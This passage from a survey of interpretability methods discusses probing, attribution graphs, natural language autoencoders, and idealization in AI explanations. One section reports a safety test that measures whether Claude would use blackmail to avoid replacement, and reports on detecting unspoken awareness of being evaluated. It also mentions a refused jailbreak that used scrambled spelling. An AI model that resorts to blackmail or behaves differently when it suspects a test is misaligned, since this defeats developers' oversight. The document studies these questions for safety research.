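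| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
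| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing the coarse part of speech, which probes predicted only slightly more accurately, lowered performance by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance fell when the property was removed.

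The result for grammatical relations is less convincing than it looks. Removing information about them meant removing 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues also restored the removed information and retrained the final layer, and accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations.

The experiment establishes that a variable can be easy to read at some point in a network and make little or no difference from there on. It does not establish that BERT ignores phrase boundaries. BERT may use them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. And when they hid the word being predicted, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points from 57.7%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

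### Replacing Texas with California

Removing information shows that a model's behavior depended on something, but replacing it with different information can show what it represented in the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic as its standard for a well-tested label.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that a feature for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

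This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the labels predicted one particular wrong answer and the model gave it. Random damage could easily have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but would hardly ever have produced "Sacramento". The experiment also bears on all three of Harding's criteria. The feature became active for a question about Dallas, the answer depended on it, and after the swap the model answered as if Dallas were in California.

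The features belong to a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate Claude, but the answer came from Claude itself. If the replacement model had imitated Claude badly, Claude would probably not have given the predicted answer.

Several descriptions of the Texas feature still fit the result. The feature might represent the state, or it might only push the model toward saying "Austin". Either way, swapping it for the California feature would produce "Sacramento". Asking the model for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas would help distinguish these descriptions. If the features represent states, the same swap should change the answer from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

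The answer "Sacramento" is also better evidence for the California label than for the Texas label, because the researchers inserted the California feature and only suppressed the Texas one. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that responds equally to Dallas, Houston and El Paso could stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for big cities in the southern United States. If the suppressed feature had meant "big southern city", the model might still have answered "Sacramento" once the California feature was in place. The reverse swap, inserting the Texas feature into a question about Oakland, would test the Texas label directly by showing whether the model answers "Austin".

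### Labels that a model writes

Šekrst and Geld note that experiments like this take a lot of human work for each prompt, and a large model has millions of features. So researchers have language models write the labels. They give the labeling model passages in which a feature was most active, and it describes what the passages have in common. They then score the label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied it to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

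The score depends only on when a feature is active, so it tests what information the feature carries, not how the model uses it. Suppose a feature is active on "sorry" and "unfortunately". The labels "words of apology" and "the model is about to soften bad news" might predict its activity equally well, though they imply different effects from turning the feature up. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish what a neuron does from something that correlates with it.

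### Turning a hidden state into text and back

A newer method describes a whole hidden state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a restricted code, and here the code is English text. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

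1. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The hidden state takes the place of one token's embedding in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages of text.
2. The reconstructor gets only this text. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the hidden state came from, with a final linear step that turns its own hidden state into a guess at the original.

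Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the developers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text snippets and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both learned from these summaries. Then reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer when the reconstructor's guess was close to the original hidden state, and the reconstructor learned to guess better. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier writing style.

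The developers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the hidden state, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The first stage of training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The text therefore loses between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

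Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this goal does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the hidden state. They ran several checks.

To test whether the verbalizer's wording carried a hidden code, researchers paraphrased its text, shuffled the points and translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

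They also edited the text and used the edited version to change the model's hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit, its carrots and its rhymes to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the hidden state. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". This could just mean that a vector made from a text about mice makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for the hidden state and intervened as before, the model gave odd numbers more often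 than it did with a random vector. The researchers warn that the behavior is brittle and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The text also contains many false claims about what the model has just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, discussed below, reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 system's claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes, trusting claims that recur at several positions, and confirming anything important by another method. This approach helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text for its hidden states kept mentioning that the user was really Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone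 had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for an explanation. They imagine a description with two clauses. The first identifies a state by listing apologetic words that activate it. The second describes what the state does by saying that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can find the right vector from the first clause alone, the second could be false or missing without lowering the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

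Suppose a verbalizer always writes "fish" for hidden states about dogs and "bird" for those about cats, and the reconstructor has learned the same convention. Reconstruction would be perfect even though every description is false. Starting from Claude's summaries and penalizing changes in style make such a convention less likely, but the reconstruction score doesn't penalize it.

In summer 2026, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reported an experiment that came close to this. The researchers trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished systems' claims about the text.

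| Starting summaries | Variance explained | True claims, start of reinforcement learning | True claims, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary system less truthful. It left false text in place, though it did remove text that didn't help the reconstructor. In another version, every summary at first ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing this within 100 training steps because the sentence was the same every time.

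In the false summaries, Claude usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have provided much of the information. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, explained 0.67 of the variance. The model and training set were also small, and even the ordinary system was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But the result supports Šekrst and Geld's main point. So does the comparison with the Opus 4.6 system, which produced much more accurate text but explained less of the variance (0.61).

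Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. When they deleted single claims from the text, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that this ordering reflects closeness to the right vector, not truth, since a score that measured truth would treat all false claims alike. But some false claims are more wrong than others, and a measure of truth could reasonably reflect that. For example, a claim that names the wrong Korean king still correctly conveys that the passage is about Korean history. Šekrst and Geld's stronger reply is that the researchers deleted only claims about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what a state *does*.

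### The case of evaluation awareness

The dispute matters most where developers can't check the text against anything else. Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude recognized a safety test without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that the engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair, and the test measures whether it will resort to blackmail. In one run, it declined and never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the verbalizer's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

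The developers turned this into a measurement. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text for any of them expressed awareness of an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 2 out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the developers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction:

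- It was higher on evaluations than on real use.
- It rose when they added a vector derived from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look like real requests, though some of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluation and use, but they deny that these checks show that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represents "artificial prompt" or "benchmark format" would also be more active on evaluations and less active after the prompt is rewritten to be more realistic.

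Some of the developers' examples support this objection. The texts they counted as showing awareness include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context". A person can recognize that a question comes from an old exam without thinking they are sitting the exam. The verbalizer also learned to write from summaries whose instructions asked for signs of genre, among other things, so it may mention genre readily.

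The vector experiment is only weak evidence that the verbalizer describes the internal state correctly. It changes the hidden states without changing the prompt, so the measure can't depend on the prompt's wording alone. But adding a vector for "this is a test" and then finding text about tests in the verbalizer's output mostly shows that the verbalizer can detect that vector.

The developers can fairly reply that they present the measure as a way to compare conditions, not as a measure of how strongly the model believes anything. For many purposes, the word "belief" is also unnecessary. If a state is more active in tests than in real use, and the model behaves better because of it, then good test results may not carry over to real use, whether the state stands for "I am being tested" or "this looks like a benchmark". The developers also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged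 as harmful or as attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The measure stayed low on these conversations even though they can look like safety tests, so a suspicious topic, at least, isn't enough to raise it.

This reply works for deciding whether to trust a test. The exact description matters more when developers want to fix the problem. Making prompts look realistic may be enough if the state represents the prompts' format, but not if the model can infer from other clues that it is being tested.

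Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two kinds of clause separately, giving the rate of false claims wherever someone can check them, and testing characterizing clauses by intervention. The experiment with rewards and penalties showed that the reconstructor makes such tests fairly easy. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden state and see whether the behavior changes as the clause predicts.

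To test whether a state represents evaluation awareness or only the format of a benchmark, researchers would need cases where the two descriptions predict different activity. Suppose a teacher pastes in an exam question and asks for help marking a student's answer. The format is that of a benchmark, but the request gives the model little reason to think it is being tested. The state should stay active if it represents the format, but not if it represents being tested. Researchers could then suppress the state during a real safety test and see whether the model's behavior changes.

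## When a simplified or false account still explains

Any usable explanation leaves out most of the network, and many also describe the rest as simpler than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation "must be wrong" if it is a second, simpler model that imitates a complicated one. Nobody would need the original if the imitation agreed with it everywhere. But an imitation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones.

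Even an imitation with nearly the same outputs can be a false account of how the original works. US courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica used race in a simple model of COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

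Rudin recommends replacing complicated models with ones that people can read. For example, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. That is good advice for courts, but nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a language model does.

Rudin's argument shows that an explanation must be incomplete, not that it must be false. For example, the statement "Deleting 'dreadful' moves Model A's output from 0.04 to 0.5" is true, though it leaves out most of what happens in Model A. The argument is stronger against an explanation that makes its own prediction for every input, as an imitation does. But an account that is wrong in places may still explain something, as much of physics does.

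### The ideal gas

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, and scientists call a deliberate distortion like this an idealization.

The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

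The constant b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol² and b is about 0.0427 L/mol. One mole at 300 K gives these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 liters | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 0.25 liters | 99.8 bar | 62.1 bar |

The false assumptions change the answer by less than half a percent in the large container, but make it about 60% too high in the small one. Physicists know roughly where the law stops working, so they can use it safely.

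A simplified equation can explain better than a more accurate one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that physicists can keep adding correction terms to the gas law, and that at low pressure each new term contributes less. The idealized version makes it obvious that interactions between molecules hardly matter at low pressure, which the longer version obscures.

Philosophers distinguish abstraction, which leaves something out without misrepresenting it, from idealization, which misrepresents something. A gas law is abstract if it doesn't mention the gas's color and idealized if it sets the attraction between molecules to zero. The London Underground map does both, since it omits the streets and straightens the tunnels.

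Whether an explanation of a network is an abstraction or an idealization can depend on the reader. A list of the three words that mattered most to a classifier is an abstraction if the reader draws no conclusion about the other words, but an idealization, or simply a mistake, if the reader concludes that they had no influence.

### What an idealization may distort

In 2007, the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations by what scientists use them for:

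- Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to solve, for example by ignoring friction. Scientists can put the friction back when they are able to handle it.
- Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that matter most to the phenomenon.
- Multiple-model idealization uses several models with conflicting assumptions, each of which captures something the others miss. For example, chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds.

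The philosopher Michael Strevens defends a strict version of minimalist idealization that allows us to distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. To apply the rule, we start with a full account of the causes and remove or distort as much as we can while the remainder still entails the event. We can therefore set the attraction between molecules to zero for the 25-liter container but not for the 0.25-liter one.

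Angela Potochnik allows more distortion. One of her examples is a model of vampire bats, which must feed every night and share blood with others that failed to find any. The model treats sharing as a repeated game between two bats, in which those that return favors do better in the long run, and so explains how sharing could evolve. It assumes the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how traits spread, but leaving them out makes it easier to see the effect of returned favors. Potochnik calls such an effect a causal pattern, meaning a regular relation, with possible exceptions, between changes in one factor and changes in another.

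Strevens could reply that these assumptions affect how quickly and reliably sharing spreads, but not whether it can spread. The two views differ more clearly for neural networks, where almost every component makes some small difference. Potochnik's standard therefore suits networks better, but it is easier to abuse. Someone who ignores real causes to reveal a pattern still has to show that the pattern exists and that it answers the question.

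### Explanation or rationalization

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses these ideas to answer the charge that explanations produced after the fact are only rationalizations. Boris Babic and colleagues had called them "fool's gold" in 2021. Fleisher restates the charge as an argument:

1. The explanation model doesn't compute the same function as the original.
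2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
3. An explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, these explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because idealized models in science have both defects and still help people understand things. The main example is LIME, which fits a linear equation to altered copies of an input, giving more weight to the closest ones. The equation is simple, sets unimportant features to zero, and concentrates on small changes, which are often the ones people care about. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have been enough.

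Developers can learn something true about a network from LIME's linear approximation, even if the network works nothing like a linear equation. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so the developers could expect the classifier to fail on a wolf photographed on grass.

Fleisher's reply defeats the claim that no explanation of this kind could provide understanding, but the comparison with the gas law is weaker in one respect. Fleisher argues that LIME's zeros flag what doesn't matter, as the gas law flags the attraction between molecules by setting it to zero. This works for the gas law because physicists already know that molecules attract one another, so they recognize the zero as a deliberate falsehood. A developer who sees a score of zero for part of an image usually doesn't know whether that part matters, so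 they will take the zero as a finding and can't tell from the score if it's wrong.

LIME can show users when its equation fits the altered copies badly, but even a good fit doesn't show how far from the original input the equation still holds. Fleisher admits that explanation methods often disagree and that people can make some of them give misleading results, so successful uses may be rare for now. On this view, trusting each explanation requires the same kind of evidence as trusting a scientific model, such as good predictions.

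### Successful idealizations and deceptive ones

Sullivan gives an example of an idealization that failed. In 2021, a Dutch health institute modeled the spread of nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads traveled only 5 km while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. The institute later dropped this assumption because it put too much blame on farms. The gas law contains falsehoods too, but the nitrogen assumption distorted the answer to a question people were using the model to settle.

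Sullivan proposes evaluating an explanation method in four stages:

1. Purpose: what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision, contesting it or finding out how to get a different one.
2. Idealization practice: what kind of simplification the method uses, and why that kind suits the purpose.
3. Ideals and rules: what the simplification has to preserve, and a test of whether it does.
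4. Presentation: whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

The method fails if it falls short at any stage or the stages don't fit together. For methods that score the importance of features, Sullivan assumes the aim is minimalist idealization and suggests three possible rules. Let b be the original model, e the explanation model, and X all the features of an input.

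- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant.
- Probability: one of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) are at considerable risk of failing as minimalist idealizations. In a 2019 comparison, the best method approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often did worse. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature.

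This evidence is good reason to check such explanations before relying on them, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong. LIME's equation is only supposed to hold near one input, so imperfect agreement across all inputs is unsurprising. Slack's classifiers show that a dishonest developer can hide something from an auditor, but not how LIME performs on classifiers that nobody has rigged.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination. The sufficiency measure that DeYoung and colleagues used is close to such a test, but it removes all the words outside the explanation at once. Elimination is stricter because it requires the decision to stay the same when any combination of those words is removed.

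Elimination also has the same flaw as sufficiency, because it tests only whether the discarded words matter, not whether the remaining word does. In the version of Model B with fixed scores, "dreadful" passes as the explanation, but "film" would too. Strevens's procedure would go on to discard "dreadful" as well, since the other two words are enough for a negative score. The correct explanation is that any one of the three words is enough for a negative score.

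As a remedy, Sullivan suggests treating LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as a case of multiple-model idealization. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. Using several methods makes deception harder, since Slack's attacks on LIME didn't work against SHAP (although attacks on SHAP did affect LIME). But there is no accepted rule for combining conflicting importance scores, whereas chemists have long experience of when to use each model of a bond. Sullivan acknowledges this problem and adds that several explanations at once can confuse people. The remedy therefore suits engineers auditing a model better than people affected by its decisions.

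### What an attention heatmap leaves out

An attention heatmap is an abstraction, since every number in it is correct. It becomes an idealization when someone treats the weights as a measure of how much each word mattered, and whether that is harmless depends on the question the heatmap is used to answer.

| What the heatmap leaves out | A question it can still answer | A question it can't answer |
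|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, or output scores in the recurrent classifier | Which positions did this head read from? | Why was the score negative rather than positive? |
| Other heads and layers | What does this head do when a name recurs? | Why did the model produce this token? |
| Mixing across words | How much weight did each hidden state get? | Did the classifier use this word? |

The output scores matter even in Model A, which has one layer and no mixing. If the score at "dreadful" were 4.5 instead of −4.5, the heatmap would be the same, but the model would classify the review as positive. The weights alone don't entail a negative output, so the heatmap fails Strevens's test as an explanation of why the output is negative.

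For the narrower question of which position contributed most to the weighted sum, it is sometimes safe to leave the scores out. The contribution of position t is αₜuₜ. If position s has more weight than position t, it also makes the larger contribution whenever

|uₜ| / |uₛ| < αₛ / αₜ

In Model B, the scores differ by a factor of at most 1.07 and the weights by a factor of at least 2, so the heatmap ranks the contributions correctly. A researcher has to check the scores once to know this. Without that check, the heatmap could mislead them, most obviously when there are attention sinks.

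In Rudin's visual example of the same omission, an image classifier's attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical on one photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the image the network attended to, but not what it did with them. Researchers often print only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem. The recurrent classifier has no separate maps to compare, because it computes one set of weights whatever the answer.

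The recurrent classifier has only one layer of attention, so an account of it loses nothing by leaving out other layers. In a transformer, leaving them out is reasonable when the goal is to explain the behavior of a single head. A researcher studying an induction head can learn from its heatmap which earlier token it attended to. If the goal is to explain the model's output, one head's heatmap covers a tiny part of the computation, and even an expert needs other evidence to know whether that part mattered.

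Mixing across words is the omission most likely to mislead people outside the field. Suppose a company screens job applications with a BiLSTM, and a developer wants to know whether the model uses applicants' first names. The attention on the name may be close to zero even though the hidden states of neighboring words carry information about it. A developer who concludes from the heatmap that the model ignores names could approve a classifier that discriminates. An interpretability researcher who reads the heatmap as showing attention to positions wouldn't draw that conclusion.

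The gas law works as an explanation partly because its users know where it is false. Treating the hidden state at a word as being about that word can likewise be a harmless simplification in a laboratory, but it can deceive applicants who read it in a rejection letter, because they have no reason to suspect that the state can be about another word.

Potochnik's view provides a better defense of heatmaps. The claim that removing the words with the most attention usually changes the decision soonest describes a causal pattern, and a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. Serrano and Smith's results support this claim for classifiers whose hidden states each drew on a single word, but much less for classifiers with recurrent encoders. Researchers therefore know at least roughly where the idealization works for this limited claim.

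### Explaining one model through another

The attribution graphs that linked Dallas to Texas and Austin describe a replacement model, which is itself a large and deliberate simplification. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they built it. Because one neuron often serves several features, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the outputs of the multi-layer perceptrons using features that are easier to interpret. If xₖ is the hidden state at layer k, the features aₖ at that layer and the imitated output ŷₗ at layer l are:

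aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

Training sets the matrices E and D to reduce the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real output, with a penalty for having many features active. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

If the transcoder replaces all the perceptrons, the resulting model often behaves differently from the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident, and prompts the original got wrong. Even so, the replacement is far from satisfying Sullivan's map rule.

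To make an attribution graph, the researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. According to the interpretability company Goodfire, this model adds the transcoder's errors back in, so the perceptrons' outputs match the original ones. It also fixes the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their original values. As a result, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original.

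The exact match between the local replacement model and the original model is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to an approximation of a function near one point. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 3.1 the line is at 9.60 and the curve at 9.61, but at x = 5 the line is at 21 and the curve at 25. To test a local replacement model, researchers have to change something and check whether the two models still agree.

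In such tests, one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighboring steps than for a long chain of them.

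The graph shows some of what the method leaves out, because error terms appear as nodes with no inputs. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see that they hadn't been able to trace the refusal to its source.

Fixing the attention patterns is more misleading, because the graph can look complete. Claude was asked when World War II ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was right, which depended on attention. This idealization fails Strevens's standard because it distorts something that made a difference. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention was not the interesting part.

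The transcoder can also make a computation look shorter than it is. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. It still shows which concepts led to "Denmark", but it gives the wrong number of steps.

Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about people. In both cases researchers reason from a convenient substitute, and similar behavior doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. But interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can make nearly the same intervention in the substitute and the original, as often as they like. They can therefore check for each claim whether the two are similar in the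 respect that matters, rather than assume it.

### Explanations that don't cite causes

Grimsley and colleagues recommend a different response to the complexity of networks: looking for non-causal explanations. They reached this view partly because they mistakenly believed that nobody can intervene surgically on attention. Their proposal still deserves consideration, since some good explanations don't seem to cite causes.

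One kind of explanation is mathematical. Whatever route people chose, they could not walk through the city of Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. This is because such a walk is possible only if at most two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did.

A similar fact about attention is that a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged. Since Model B's output scores are nearly equal, this explains why shuffling the weights barely changes its output, and does so better than a list of attempted shuffles. It may also explain the results for many of the texts on which Jain and Wallace's shuffling had little effect. But because it explains why the weights *don't* matter, it doesn't support using them to explain a negative score.

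Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend minimal-model explanations, which lead to much the same result. These explain why systems that differ in their details behave alike by showing mathematically that the details are irrelevant. Physicists can use them to explain why very different substances behave alike near certain changes of state. Grimsley and colleagues find the approach promising for language models because the mathematics doesn't have to correspond to the system part by part.

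Suppose eight classifiers start training from different random parameters and end up giving the same answers but with different attention heatmaps. A minimal-model explanation of their agreement would show why the differences between them, including their attention weights, are irrelevant to the answers. Observing that the answers agree isn't enough to show this. Such an explanation would be valuable, but it would account for a regularity across many models, and someone asking about one output would still need a different explanation.

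Grimsley and colleagues also mention explanations that use a model of a system and a "justificatory step" connecting the two. Replacement models fit this description well, but their justificatory step consists of interventions, so explanations that use them still depend on causal evidence.

### Making an idealized explanation testable

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanations produced with explainability methods should make testable predictions. They are mainly concerned with scientists who use a network to form hypotheses about the world, for example about a disease, but the demand is just as reasonable for claims about the network itself. They recall a complaint by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin that, with enough effort, people could invent an evolutionary purpose for any trait. It is about as easy to invent a reason why a classifier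 attended to a word.

A useful test separates an explanation from its rivals. Lemons cured sailors of scurvy, which fits both "citrus juice cures scurvy" and "something in fresh lemons cures scurvy". Boiled lemon juice often failed, which counted against the broader claim long before anyone had identified vitamin C. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E:

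[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

It ranges from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H explains E perfectly.

Suppose H is "the review scored as negative because of 'dreadful'" and its only rival is "this classifier scores every film review as negative". Both fit the heatmap and the output, and we consider them equally likely. We then delete "dreadful", and the probability of "negative" drops to about 0.5. Call this result E. If E had a 95% chance under H and a 5% chance under the rival, P(H | E) is 0.95 and P(H | not E) is 0.05. H therefore scores 0.9 and its rival −0.9. Looking at the heatmap again would give each a score of 0, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

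Testing an idealization is harder because we already know it is false somewhere. Carbon dioxide in a 0.25-liter container refutes the claim that the ideal gas law holds at all pressures, but not the claim that it holds at low pressures. An idealized explanation of a network likewise needs a stated range of inputs and interventions, and a stated tolerance for error, which approximate causal abstraction makes precise. Researchers should state both before the test, because otherwise they can dismiss any failure as outside the range.

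Current practice is looser than this. When Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanisms in their graphs, they usually changed several features at once, tried the change at different layers, and used the layer where it had the largest effect. They mostly checked whether the effect went in the right direction. They call this validation very coarse and note that their graphs make much more detailed predictions than these experiments tested.

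How much error is acceptable also depends on what people use the explanation for. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses, but suggests that explanations of a model's own behavior may have to meet a stricter standard of truth. The distinction is reasonable. If a flawed explanation of a network leads a biologist to a hypothesis about a disease, experiments on the disease can still confirm or refute it. But if someone wants to understand the network itself, an error in the explanation is harmless only when it doesn't change the answer to their question.

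## When a higher-level algorithm explains a network

A complete list of a network's operations describes the network exactly, but it doesn't by itself answer the questions that make people want explanations. The Stanford AI Lab's examples of such questions are whether a model treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy.

A short algorithm would be easier to use, but people can write many that give the right outputs, and the network may work like none of them. Geiger and colleagues want to rule out such "just-so" stories with causal abstraction, a formal relation that holds when a simple algorithm predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed system.

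### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the others. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm a group of network variables, such as a few neurons, and a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's value. The groups can't overlap, and the alignment leaves out any network variables not in a group.

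The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

where τ translates the network's values and ω translates the intervention. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm, and we must get the same answer both ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't say where in the network each variable is represented. The separate groups do.

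An abstraction can ignore variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of one variable. Merging values can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If we say the bird pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet target. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" removes the mistake.

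### Swapping values in a network that adds

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. Someone suspects that it first calculates s = x + y, keeps w = z separately, and then adds s and w. To test whether a particular neuron holds s, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. Here s is 4, w is 5 and the output is 9.
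2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. Here s is 9, w is 6 and the output is 15.
3. Go back to the base input, replace s with 9 and finish the calculation. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the neuron's value from the source run into the base run, and check whether the network outputs 14.

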